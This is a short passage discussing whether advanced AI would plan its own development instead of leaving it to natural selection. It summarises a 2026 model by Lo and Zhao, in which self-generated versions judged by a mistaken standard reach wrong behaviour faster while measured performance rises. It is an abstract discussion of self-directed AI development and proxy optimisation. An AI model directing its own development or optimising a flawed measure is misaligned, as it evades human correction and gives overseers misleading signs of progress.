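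Boudry and Friederich thought that advanced AI would probably plan its own development rather than leave it to a blind process, so natural selection would matter less. That may be true, but planned development could also go wrong. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population can adjust to a changed environment. In its model, natural selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. Adaptation is faster when individuals learn and pass on what they learn, and fastest when they also generate several versions of themselves and keep the best, provided that the learning works well enough. But if they judge those versions by a mistaken standard, trying more versions leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner, even while their measured performance improves. Selection by real results can eventually correct the mistake in this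 model, though perhaps only slowly.
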